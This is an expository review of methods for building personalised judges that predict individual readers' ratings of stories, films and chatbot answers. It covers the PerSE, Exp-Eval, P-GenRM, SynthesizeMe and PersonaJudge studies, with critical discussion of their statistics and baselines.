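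Reasoning may also cause a judge to miss some of what readers prefer in fiction. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* compares models trained directly on texts and preferences with models that see only scores on written criteria and automatic checks. In creative writing, humour and peer review, 61% to 85% of the shared preference could be put into words, compared with at least 85% in coding, mathematics, journalism and law. A judge that must explain itself before deciding may give too much weight to the part that is easy to explain.

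On this evidence, a developer with tens of thousands of choices should train the judge to give its verdict directly. For a developer with a few thousand, reasoning followed by reinforcement learning is a reasonable alternative. A fair comparison would give both versions the same base model and pairs.

The training labels for these judges also came from very different sources. LitBench used forum votes, Li and colleagues relied partly on screenwriters, and StoryReward relied mostly on language models and assumptions about human writing. A judge meant for everyone in practice reflects the preferences of whoever supplied its labels, as Li and colleagues acknowledge about theirs.

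### The parts of a rating

How much a personalised judge can add depends on why readers' ratings differ. A simple model splits reader u's rating of text i into five parts:

y_ui = μ + q_i + b_u + t_ui + ε_ui

Here μ is the overall average rating. The text's quality, q_i, is how far above or below that average readers in general rate it. The reviewer's leniency, b_u, is how far this person's ratings tend to be above or below other people's. Personal taste, t_ui, is how much more or less this person likes this text than its quality and their leniency would predict, counting only the difference that would recur if they reread it. Noise, ε_ui, is the rest of the difference, such as the effect of a bad mood or a misclick.

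Take an invented set of ratings in which these parts vary independently. Their variances add up to 3.0. A judge that knows some of the parts exactly can do no better than add them up, and its correlation with the ratings is then the square root of the share of variance it knows:

| Part | Variance | Best correlation when this part and those above are known |
|---|---|---|
| Text quality | 1.0 | √(1.0/3.0) = 0.58 |
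| Reviewer leniency | 0.8 | √(1.8/3.0) = 0.77 |
| Personal taste | 0.7 | √(2.5/3.0) = 0.91 |
| Noise | 0.5 | unpredictable |

Adding leniency raises the correlation from 0.58 to 0.77, more than adding taste does, but it doesn't help a judge choose between drafts for one reader because it shifts all of that reader's ratings equally. Within one reader's ratings the variance is therefore 2.2, and the best possible correlation is √(1.0/2.2) = 0.67 with quality alone and √(1.7/2.2) = 0.88 with quality and taste. If the parts follow normal distributions, a judge with these correlations picks the reader's favourite of two drafts 74% of the time using quality alone and 84% of the time using both. Personalisation could therefore add at most ten percentage points here, and a real judge would gain less because it has to estimate taste from limited data.

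When many people each rate many of the same texts, each text's average rating shows its quality and each person's average shows their leniency. But if each person rates each text only once, the ratings give only the combined variance of taste and noise, which is 1.2 in the example. Adding readers and texts makes the estimate of that total more precise but doesn't separate taste from noise. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* covers 317 million judgements and still has a single term for "noise & personal preference".

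Repeat ratings separate taste from noise. If a reader rates the same story twice, quality, leniency and taste cancel out of the difference between the two ratings, leaving only the noise in each. In the example, the variance of these differences would be 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. Half of that is the noise variance, 0.5, which leaves 0.7 for taste. The gap between the ratings should be long enough for readers to forget their first answer, since remembering it makes them look more consistent than they are. The same repeat ratings are used later to estimate the noise ceiling.

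### What low agreement in HANNA means

Chhun and colleagues measured how reliable HANNA's ratings are with an intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variance that comes from real differences between stories. Their figures apply to the average of three raters. The last column converts them to a single rater with the standard Spearman–Brown formula, r₁ = r₃ / (3 − 2r₃):

| Criterion | Average of three raters | 95% interval | Single rater |
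|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.18 to 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Empathy | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Surprise | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Engagement | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 0.48 to 0.63 | 0.30 |

For surprise, only about a ninth of the variance in individual ratings reflects something that raters share about the stories. Leniency, taste and noise all lower this share, and so would a set of stories that hardly differed in how surprising they were. A low share therefore doesn't show that the rest is taste, or that a personalised judge could predict it. No rater scored the same story twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement would recur.

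Raters agreed less about whether a story was coherent than about whether it was engaging. Coherence should depend less on taste, so some of that disagreement is probably noise. Chhun and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.28 per task, expected each task to take 90 to 120 seconds, and rejected judgements made in under 30 seconds. They report that three annotators covered more than 78% of the dataset, so the figures depend heavily on those annotators' habits.

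Predicting a person's choices from their earlier ones gives better evidence of stable taste, because noise can't be predicted. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to each read 100 pairs of short passages and choose the one they preferred in each pair, and found that they agreed very little. A small language model fine-tuned on 90 of one person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 75.8% accuracy. The same kind of model predicted the majority's choice with 67.7% accuracy, about the same as a general model that had seen none of the data.

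Individuals were easier to predict than the majority, which suggests that their disagreements were not mostly noise. But this task was easier than choosing between drafts, because the passages came from old novels, modern fiction, poems and Reddit stories, and the researchers paired many of them at random. A model could do well just by learning that someone dislikes nineteenth-century prose, which would not help it choose between two modern stories written from the same premise.

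### Choosing the unit

The judge's intended use sometimes determines whom to model. A magazine that prints one story for all its subscribers needs one verdict, however much their tastes differ, so it should train a consensus judge on its own subscribers' choices. A consensus judge is also enough for discarding incoherent drafts that almost nobody would like.

When different readers can receive different texts, a small pilot shows whether personalising is worthwhile. For example, 30 likely readers could rate the same 20 texts, then rate five of them again a few weeks later. The 600 first ratings and 150 repeats would be enough to estimate the noise variance with a standard error of about 12%, and the other parts of the variance more roughly. The pilot texts should be as similar to one another as the drafts the judge will compare. If ratings vary much less with individual taste than with quality,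 personal data would add little.

If readers' tastes differ a lot, the groups they belong to may account for most of the difference. Marco and colleagues trained a separate preference model for each reader in their five datasets, then grouped the readers by which text features mattered most in their models. This produced two clusters that largely matched expertise, although the clustering used no information about the readers themselves. Non-experts mostly cared about readability and richness of language, while experts cared more about how themes develop. Readers from general audiences, including HANNA's, mostly fell into one cluster, and literature students were divided between the two. The datasets also contain different stories, which may explain part of the division.

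A group model can predict ratings better when the group's members share more of their taste. Suppose that, in the earlier example, group membership explains 0.6 of the 0.7 variance in taste. A judge that models the group's taste can reach a correlation of √(1.6/2.2) = 0.85 within one reader's ratings, close to the 0.88 for a judge that models the individual's taste. If membership explains only 0.1, the group judge reaches 0.71, barely better than a judge that models only quality. The developer must also know which group a new reader belongs to. Statistical methods can learn the groups from ratings instead of using labels such as "expert", but they need some ratings from each new reader to place them in a group.

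An individual model is necessary when people in the same group still disagree consistently and the judge has to serve each of them. It suits readers who will use the system often enough to supply data. Chung and colleagues got about 70% accuracy from 15 choices per person, so most of the benefit came from those first few choices, at least for their varied passages.

| Unit | When to use it | Data needed |
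|---|---|---|
| Everyone | One text serves all readers, or taste varies little | Thousands of choices from the intended audience, with few per person |
| Group | Members share most of their taste, and new readers are easy to place | Many members of each group rating the same texts |
| One person | Taste differs within groups, and the reader will return | At least 15 choices or ratings per person, preferably closer to 100, with some texts that others have rated and some repeats |

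Texts rated by several people matter even for a model of one person. If a reader has rated only stories that nobody else has rated, a high rating may mean either that the story suits this reader in particular or that everyone would like it.

A neutral option is useful when readers compare two stories. If ten readers out of twenty pick each story, they may form two camps with opposite tastes, or they may all be indifferent and choosing at random. Personalisation helps only in the first case, and forced choices don't show which case applies. However, neutral answers leave fewer clear preferences to train on.

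Written reasons can show what a disagreement is about. "Too slow for me" suggests taste, while a complaint about an event that never happens in the story suggests careless reading. General descriptions of taste are less specific than reasons tied to particular texts, and less useful. Chung and colleagues also asked their readers 34 survey questions, including which genres and qualities they like, but adding the answers did not reliably improve on a model trained only on the person's choices.

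## Fine-tuning a judge to read a reviewer's past reviews

Few readers supply enough data to train a model of their own. A developer can instead train one model on many reviewers to predict a reviewer's rating from a few of their past reviews. A new reviewer then supplies only a short profile, and the model needs no further training. PerSE, which Wang and colleagues developed in 2023 and published in 2024, was the first judge of this kind to be worked out in detail.

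### Two datasets

Wang and colleagues built Per-MPST, a dataset of film reviews, from MPST, an existing collection of plot synopses and IMDb reviews. Each review has a text and a score from 1 to 10. They grouped the reviews by reviewer and dropped reviewers with fewer than six, so each remaining reviewer had at least five past reviews for a profile and one to predict. They made versions with one to five reviews per profile. The main results use the version with three, which has 920 test examples from 92 reviewers.

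Per-DOC contains pairs of plots that a language model wrote from the same premise, each with a setting, a list of characters and an outline. It has 7,000 examples from 403 annotators. They compared the plots on five aspects:

- interestingness
- surprise
- character development, meaning whose characters or events they cared about more
- ending
- adaptability, meaning which plot would make the more interesting book or film

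Two plots take up a lot of space in a prompt, so each profile holds a single past pair and the annotator's choice.

### Disguising the films

Language models are trained on a lot of text about well-known films, so they can predict a rating from a film's reputation without judging its plot. This is a form of contamination, where a model's training data includes material from the test.

To measure it, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 film synopses and asked for each film's title and score. They counted a film as memorised if GPT-4 named it correctly. They then repeated the test with the names changed, and again with the plots also summarised. The correlations are between GPT-4's scores and the films' scores on IMDb:

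| Synopsis | Films recognised | Pearson, recognised films | Pearson, other films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Names changed | 57.5% | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Names changed and plot summarised | 27.0% | 0.62 | 0.23 |

Recognised films are also more famous, so the two groups may differ in other ways. A second test, with 200 pairs of films, gives more direct evidence. In the 68 disguised pairs where GPT-4 recognised only one film, it favoured that film 40 percentage points more often than the real scores justified.

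Wang and colleagues therefore disguised every film in Per-MPST. An open model with 30 billion parameters listed the names in each synopsis and proposed replacements. Glenn and Iris Holland, for example, became William and Emily Thompson. The researchers used this list to substitute the names instead of letting the model rewrite the synopsis, because the model might have invented details. The same model then summarised the plot.

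GPT-4 could still name more than a quarter of the films despite the disguise. Summarising also removed information that a judge needs. One synopsis in a printed profile describes a car crash with a single survivor and stops at the title credits, although the reviewer gave the film a 10 for its story and creepiness.

### Training

Each training example is a prompt and the answer the model should learn to give. For film reviews, the prompt contains synopses the reviewer has already reviewed, with their comments and scores, followed by a new synopsis. The answer is the reviewer's own comment on the new film, followed by their score. For plot pairs, the answer is the plot the annotator chose on the given aspect.

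Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of LLaMA-2. In the notation used earlier, with profile p_u, new text x, comment e_u and rating y_u, standard fine-tuning minimises:

loss = −ln P(e_u | x, p_u) − ln P(y_u | x, p_u, e_u)

The first term covers the comment and the second covers the score. Most of the loss comes from the wording of the comment, because a comment contains many words and a score is a single number. PerSE learned to write more like the reviewers. Its comments had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.294 against the real ones, compared with 0.252 for GPT-4's. The two models' BERTScores were almost identical, at 0.834 and 0.831, so the improvement may be mostly in style.

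PerSE was trained on about nine-tenths of the reviewers and tested on the rest, so it can't succeed by memorising individual reviewers' tastes.

The training and test films in Per-MPST probably overlap, because the researchers ran matrix factorisation on this dataset, and that recommender-system method needs other people's ratings of the same film. They ruled it out for Per-DOC because neither the test plots nor the test annotators appear in the training data. If Per-MPST's training data included test films with other reviewers' scores, PerSE could have learned which films people generally like. GPT-4 could not have learned this from the training data, although it recognised some of the films.

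### Results against the baselines

The reviewer-average baseline predicts the mean of the reviewer's past ratings without using the new text. Matrix factorisation represents each reviewer and each film as a short list of numbers, learned from ratings alone, and combines the two lists to predict a rating. The remaining baselines are general models that were given the same prompts as PerSE but were not fine-tuned. The last column shows results on Amazon book reviews, which were not in PerSE's training data.

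| Judge | Film ratings (Kendall) | Plot pairs (accuracy) | Book ratings (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.094 | 47.9% | 0.124 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.147 | 47.0% | 0.112 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.181 | 50.1% | 0.146 |
| Reviewer average | 0.230 | 47.7% | 0.177 |
| GPT-4 | 0.253 | 52.9% | 0.162 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.269 | – | – |
| PerSE 7B | 0.263 | 57.6% | 0.219 |
| PerSE 13B | 0.293 | 60.2% | 0.237 |

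Fine-tuning doubled the Kendall correlation of LLaMA-2 13B on film ratings. The fine-tuned model, PerSE 13B, also beat a model five times as large that had not been fine-tuned. Its lead over simple methods was much smaller. Matrix factorisation, which does not use the plot text, did slightly better than PerSE 7B and came within 0.024 of PerSE 13B. These correlations pool all reviewers, so a method can achieve a good part of them just by predicting lower scores for harsh reviewers.

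For the courtroom film described earlier, the harsh reviewer gave a score of 2 and the generous reviewer gave a 6. PerSE predicted 1 and 8. GPT-4 predicted 7 and 6, which was exactly right for the generous reviewer but far too high for the harsh one. PerSE separated the two reviewers far better than GPT-4, but each reviewer's average past score would have separated them almost as well.

On plot pairs, the reviewer average is barely meaningful as a baseline. With only one past choice to use, it answers "Plot A" if the annotator chose Plot A last time. PerSE 13B scored between 57.0% and 62.1% on the five aspects. GPT-4 scored close to 50% on three of them but 59.6% on surprise, where PerSE scored 61.6%, a difference of about three correct answers out of 161.

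The book test has only 120 examples, each with one past review. The original data gave only the books' titles, so the researchers used a language model to add brief descriptions. With so few examples, a Kendall correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, and PerSE leads GPT-4 by 0.075. The test is therefore weak evidence that the judge transfers to a new domain.

### The headline gains and newer models

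In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report relative gains over GPT-4 of 15.8% on film ratings, 13.7% on plot pairs and 46.01% on book ratings. The absolute gains are 7.3 percentage points in accuracy on plot pairs and 0.075 in Kendall correlation on book ratings. On film ratings, PerSE's Kendall correlation was 0.293 and GPT-4's was 0.253, an absolute gain of 0.040. Ignoring ties, this means that PerSE put 64.7% of pairs of ratings in the right order, compared with 62.7% for GPT-4.

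The GPT-4 in these comparisons dates from June 2023. Ueda and Takayanagi (2025), in *PREFINE*, retrained PerSE on newer models and compared it with GPT-4o from August 2024. They needed a judge for their own story generator, and they gave the film judges four past reviews instead of three:

| Judge | Film ratings (Kendall) | Plot pairs (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| PerSE on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.307 | 63.3% |
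| PerSE on Gemma 3 12B | 0.246 | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.324 | 47.6% |

GPT-4o outperformed PerSE on film ratings without any fine-tuning, but did no better than guessing on plot pairs. The difference may come from the profiles. Four scored reviews show how harshly a reviewer rates, which a capable model can use directly, and the model may also recognise the film. A single past choice between two plots shows very little about the reviewer.

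Fine-tuning may therefore have helped on plot pairs by teaching PerSE what Per-DOC's annotators generally prefer. Wang and colleagues did not compare PerSE with a judge fine-tuned on the same pairs without the profiles. They did test judges without profiles on film ratings, and these did poorly, but they had not been trained to predict an average reader's rating.

### Profile length, review order and joint training

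PerSE 13B improved as the profile grew from one review to five. Most other judges did worse with five reviews than with four, which Wang and colleagues attribute to longer and noisier prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewer-average baseline also got worse, and it uses no prompt. An average of five ratings should normally predict better than an average of four. The five-review test set has 833 examples and the four-review set has 906, so some of the decline may come from the change in examples.

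The researchers also shuffled the reviews in each profile and repeated the test three times. PerSE's results varied less than those of the untrained LLaMA-2 models, and varied even less with longer profiles. Some of the variation may not come from the order of the reviews, because the models generated text partly at random and so could score the same prompt differently each time. Averaging several runs per prompt would reduce this noise and might raise the correlations.

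For plot pairs, one model trained on all five aspects beat models trained on one aspect each on interestingness, surprise and ending, but did worse on adaptability and character development. Wang and colleagues suggest that these last two depend more on a plot's setting, which is more structured and so easier to learn from one aspect's data. The joint model also saw several times as many examples. The test sets have 161 to 234 examples per aspect, so small differences between aspects could be chance.

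### Does preference training make models less personal?

Wang and colleagues partly attribute the untrained models' poor results to preference training, in which developers train a model on feedback pooled from many people. They argue that this training pulls models towards common values and makes them less likely to write negative reviews, and that fine-tuning on personal data easily reverses these effects.

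Their experiments don't isolate this cause, because they never compare the same model before and after preference training. One result counts against it. Mistral 7B, which they describe as a pre-trained model, had a Kendall correlation of 0.106 on film ratings, hardly better than the 0.094 of LLaMA-2 7B, which had preference training. Fine-tuning raised Mistral's correlation to 0.250. A model can evidently be poor at this task without preference training, perhaps because it hasn't been trained on the task.

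*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of three models on tasks that depend on examples in the prompt, such as predicting one person's survey answers from that person's earlier answers. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On eight tests of general ability, instruction tuning raised accuracy more often than it lowered it, so the models had not simply become worse at using examples.

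However, two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answer an individual would prefer, the task in the study most like personalised judging. Accuracy on this task rose from 38.0% to 44.6% for Gemma and fell from 52.0% to 46.3% for Qwen. Instruction tuning also includes much more than preference training, so these results can't show which part of it causes the harm.

In a controlled experiment, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*) trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism over collectivism. They tried three common training methods and tested the models throughout. As training continued, the models chose the favoured side more often by default and became worse at answering from the other side when told to. Mostly they could no longer recognise which answer matched the other view. Training them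 only to recognise that answer restored much of the lost ability and left most of the default preference in place.

That recovery resembles the one in PerSE, where modest fine-tuning made chat models much better at predicting individual ratings. But the training in this experiment was deliberately one-sided, while real feedback covers many topics and includes disagreement. The models also received a written description of the other view instead of someone's past ratings. So preference training can make a model less adaptable, but nobody has shown that it explains the poor results on film reviews. A developer can test that explanation cheaply by fine-tuning both the pre-trained and the chat version of a model on the same reviews.

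### Limits of PerSE's evidence

Per-DOC's test results come from only 15 to 18 annotators for each aspect. Hundreds of examples reduce the error from individual choices, but a few unusual annotators can still shift the average. A larger test would need more annotators and several past choices from each.

Per-MPST has more reviewers, but they rated films, and the judge is given only a plot summary. One reviewer in a printed example writes "Miscast!", and another complains that the book was better. A plot summary doesn't describe the casting or the quality of the adaptation, so the low correlations partly reflect missing information. A judge that read a whole story might predict its reader's rating better. But success on film reviews doesn't show that a judge can predict reactions to written stories.

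A reviewer's taste can also change, which breaks the assumption that it stays fixed. If a reader has tired of horror, their reviews would appear inconsistent, and the old ones in the profile would skew the judge's predictions. Where reviews are dated, a developer could build each profile only from reviews written before the one being predicted, then check whether accuracy falls as the time between them grows.

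### Explanation-guided distillation

PerSE learns to write a comment before its score, but its training never checks whether the comment improves the score. *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (Ghari, Peters and colleagues, Apple, 2026) addresses this problem. It uses distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, and the small model was Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

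The method, Exp-Eval, divides the judge into two trained parts:

1. The teacher assesses each training example on a few criteria, with a short explanation and a score for each.
2. A rating module learns to predict the human rating from the example and the teacher's explanations.
3. An explainer module learns to imitate those explanations, so the teacher isn't needed later.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the explainer for explanations that help the rating module predict the real human rating.

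If p is the probability that the rating module gives to the real rating after reading an explanation, the reward is:

reward = σ(ln p) = p / (1 + p)

Suppose a user gave a book four stars. A vague explanation might lead the rating module to give four stars a probability of 0.2, for a reward of 0.17. An explanation that identifies why the book suits this user might raise the probability to 0.5 and the reward to 0.33. The explainer can therefore depart from the teacher's wording when a different explanation predicts the rating better.

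One of the tests was predicting users' ratings on Goodreads, a website for book reviews. GPT-OSS-120B summarised ten of the user's past reviews and ten of the book's reviews, including the ratings, and the judge predicted the user's rating from these summaries. Training used 45,000 pairs of users and books. The 1,912 test pairs contained only new users and new books:

| Judge | Kendall |
|---|---|
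| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 0.154 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, untrained | 0.165 |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B, untrained | 0.195 |
| Gemma trained to reason, then rate | 0.108 |
| Gemma trained to rate directly | 0.255 |
| Exp-Eval, explainer trained by imitation only | 0.217 |
| Exp-Eval, with reinforcement learning | 0.288 |

As with the consensus judges of stories, training the judge to imitate reasoning made it worse than a judge that gave its rating directly, and reasoning helped only once training rewarded the outcome. The 95% interval for the reasoning judge's final lead over the direct judge is 0.006 to 0.058, so the improvement is probably real but could be very small.

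It is unclear how much of this result depends on the reviewer's personal tastes. The user summaries drew on past ratings, so they could reveal which reviewers are generous, and the study has no baseline that predicts each reviewer's average rating. The book summaries drew on other readers' ratings, so the judge also had evidence of how much people generally liked the book. A newly written story would have no such ratings. The Kendall correlation of 0.288 is close to PerSE's 0.293 on films, but the two judges had different information and predicted ratings on different scales.

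No people assessed the explanations, and they need separate checking before anyone relies on them. A language model accepted 99.9% of the explanations for book ratings as useful. This test was lenient, because the model still accepted 84.6% after Ghari and colleagues replaced the text for two criteria in each explanation with generic statements.

### P-GenRM

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, is a more direct successor to PerSE. It trains a judge that reads a user's past choices between chatbot answers. The judge describes what the user probably wants in the present situation, turns this description into weighted criteria and scores each new answer against them.

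The judge first imitates worked examples from OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then gives it one point when the user's preferred answer gets the higher score, and up to half a point when its reasoning covers the user's stated or inferred preferences. A last stage concentrates on difficult pairs. The results below are accuracies on choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model except in the second row:

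| Judge | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| o3, prompted to infer the user's criteria | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| Reward model trained on pooled choices | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, imitation only | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| P-GenRM, all three stages | 72.7% | 65.3% |

Unlike PerSE, this study compares its personalised judge with a consensus judge trained on the same population. Pooled training improves on the untrained model by about 11 points on each dataset, and personalisation adds another 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. Developers may see smaller gains from personalisation, because the benchmark's creators selected users whose choices seemed to depend on personal preferences. The Chatbot Arena figures have standard errors of about two points.

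Averaging the judge's scores over several runs improves accuracy further. With 16 runs based on the user's own history and 8 based on the histories of similar users, accuracy reached 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. With only the 8 runs based on similar users, it fell to 66.9% and 57.7%, no better than the pooled reward model on Chatbot Arena and clearly worse on PRISM. The user's own history therefore gave the judge information that similar users' histories did not. Zhang and colleagues did not test the judge on stories, though, and these results are for chatbot answers, where people may want different lengths or levels of detail.

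## Prompting a general model with a reviewer's description or past judgements

PerSE and its successors need thousands of training examples. Without these, a developer can leave a general language model unchanged and put information about the reviewer into the prompt. This information can be a demographic description, a persona that a model infers from the reviewer's past choices, or the past judgements themselves, with or without the reviewer's reasons.

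Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared how well these kinds of information help a model predict people's ratings. They measured the gain from each kind as:

gain = mean of [−ln P(y | x)] − mean of [−ln P(y | x, information about the rater)]

Here P is the probability that the model gives to y, the person's actual rating of text x. If the information raises this probability from 0.4 to 0.5, the gain for that rating is ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22.

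Past ratings improved predictions on all four of the largest datasets, which cover survey answers and judgements about hate speech, toxicity and morality. Short profiles that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from the same ratings kept more than 70% of the gain. Demographic facts added little, except in a political survey, where people's political affiliation predicted many of their answers.

A profile written from someone's ratings can't contain more information about them than the ratings do, so its lower score is expected. Its advantage is that the person can read and correct it. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned a small model for each kind of information, so the gains may differ in size for a prompted model.

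### Demographic descriptions

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave models a description of a person and two possible responses to a question, then asked which response the person had preferred or given. They also asked the models to rate their certainty from 1 to 100, and counted 80 or more as confident. These are the results for GPT-4, the best of the four models they tested. Guessing would score 50%.

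| Data | Accuracy | Share of confident cases | Accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 94.6% | 46% | 94% |
| PRISM (chatbot answers) | 72.8% | 12% | 90% |
| OpinionQA (US opinion survey) | 63.5% | 16% | 80% |
| Reactions to sad news stories | 59.1% | under 1% | 4 of 4 correct |

The Reddit task barely tests personalisation, because one of the two responses openly reveals something in the description. Excluding the task lowers GPT-4's average accuracy from 72.5% to 65%.

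Dong and colleagues blame "persona sparsity", meaning that the description contains too little information relevant to the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, reveals little about their favourite drink. To test this, they cut the description down to the person's religion. GPT-4's accuracy on the opinion survey fell from 63% to 59%, and the number of cases in which it was confident fell from 480 to 10. On PRISM, accuracy stayed at 73%, which the researchers attribute to one of the two chatbot answers often being plainly better. The rest of the description evidently added nothing there, and a judge with no description might have done as well.

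People given the same descriptions did about as well as GPT-4. Three crowd workers predicted each of 300 survey answers, and their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was right in 79% of the cases where it was confident, and the crowd in 71% of the cases where they were, but each had fewer than 50 such cases, so the difference could easily be chance. Strangers' guesses are therefore a poor substitute for a reviewer's own ratings when testing a judge.

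### Personas inferred from past choices

A persona based on someone's choices is more likely to cover what matters for the task. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, developed a way to write one from as few as five choices between chatbot answers. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads one of the user's past questions and the two answers. Knowing nothing about the user, it suggests why they might prefer one answer and predicts their choice. The program discards the reasoning if the prediction is wrong.
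2. The program repeats this with ten random subsets of the user's choices. It keeps the batch of reasoning that best helps the model predict other choices by the same user, which the program has held back for checking.
3. The model writes a persona from the surviving reasoning and choices. Its instructions for this step come from an automatic search for wording that produced useful personas for other users.
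4. With the persona in the prompt, the program repeats the first two steps to select the most informative past choices as examples.

The judge then receives the persona and the selected examples with each new pair of answers.

The checks are meant to address the problem that users' choices come without reasons. If a user prefers a short, funny answer to a long, serious one, the model may conclude that they like brevity when they actually liked the joke, and it would still predict that choice correctly. A random guess between two answers is also right half the time. The held-back choices should expose wrong explanations, but the method reserves only a fifth of each user's choices for checking. The median user in the Chatbot Arena data has seven choices, so the check often rests on one or two.

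Ryan and colleagues tested the method on PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark they built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept users with at least five choices, then used GPT-4o-mini to select questions on which reasonable people might prefer different answers. They also removed pairs on which five general models all agreed. This left 131 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users and about 720 of 1,396 PRISM users. The filtering removed the easy pairs, so judges score much lower on this version of PRISM than in the 2024 study. Zhang and colleagues also used PersonalRewardBench for P-GenRM.

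These are accuracies with Llama models of two sizes:

| Judge | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompted* | | | | |
| No information about the user | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | – | – | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Running notes on the user | 58.1% | 57.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Persona only | 59.2% | 53.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
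| Persona and examples | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| *Trained reward model* | | | | |
| No information about the user | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |
| Persona and examples | 69.7% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 63.4% |

The 4.4-point gain on Chatbot Arena reported in the abstract is the 70B model's lead over the judge with running notes. Its lead over the same model without user information is 5.3 points. On PRISM, the best prompt gained 3.4 points. The 95% intervals for prompted judges are about ±4 points on Chatbot Arena and just over ±1 point on PRISM.

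All of the 70B model's gain came from the examples. It did slightly worse with a persona alone than with no information, and adding a persona to the examples did not help. Personas were more useful to the 8B model. The researchers had used the 70B model to optimise the 8B model's instructions for writing them.

The personas may have had little effect partly because they are too general. PRISM's users had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched its user's statement. Of the personas written by the 70B model, 56% did, but 46% to 47% strongly matched the statement of a randomly chosen user, so much of their content would apply to many people.

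The trained reward models in the table learned from tens of thousands of pooled choices. Even without information about the user, they beat the best prompted judge of the same size by about six to ten points. Adding personas, with or without examples, improved three of six such models, but all the improvements were within the margin of error. A developer with a large set of choices from the right population should therefore train a consensus judge before trying to infer personas.

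The method also improved accuracy in 12 of 14 tests on newer Qwen, GPT and Gemini models, typically by one to three points. The exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on Chatbot Arena, where Pro's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained these models on the public Chatbot Arena data.

### Past judgements with reasons

For PersonaJudge, He and colleagues collected people's actual reasons instead of having a model guess them. They hired 32 professional annotators, who made 4,200 judgements of chatbot replies. Annotators chose the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmless reply in the other, and could also answer "neutral". Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, of which 40 supplied examples for prompts and the other 60 were used for testing.

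The researchers logged mouse movements, clicks and scrolling while the annotators worked. Afterwards, each annotator watched a replay of their screen and explained their decision aloud. The judge could receive the past judgements alone or with the logs, the transcribed reasons or both.

PersonaJudge first prompts a model to predict whether a particular annotator would have a preference. Half of the examples in this prompt are neutral. If the model predicts a preference, PersonaJudge prompts it again to predict which reply the annotator would choose.

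The accuracies below are averages over four models and over prompts with one, two, four or eight examples. Guessing would score 33%.

| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgements and logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgements, logs and reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Judgements and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

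Adding reasons to the prompt helped most, while adding the logs made the predictions worse in every comparison. It is hard to tell what someone thought of a reply from a list of clicks and pauses. A summary of the logs, such as how long the person spent on each reply, might work better.

Average accuracy on harmlessness rose from 44.4% with one example to 50.0% with four, and on helpfulness from 49.1% to 51.9%. Using eight examples barely raised either average further.

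He and colleagues recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight judgements and reasons. It scored 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than without examples. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose this setting from 64 after seeing the test results. After they corrected for the number of settings, only three gains on harmlessness and none on helpfulness remained significant. All four models were more than a year old when the study appeared, and newer ones may use the examples better.

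### How personal the predictions were

Examples from any annotator can help a model by showing it what the task involves. To test for this effect, He and colleagues replaced each person's own examples with other annotators' examples. Accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness. Both differences were significant, so the judge was using information specific to the person.

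With that information, PersonaJudge did not clearly outperform a predictor that always gives the annotator's most frequent answer. Its average accuracy was 1.9 points lower on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. The recommended setting scored eight to nine points higher than the predictor, but the researchers again picked that setting using the same test data.

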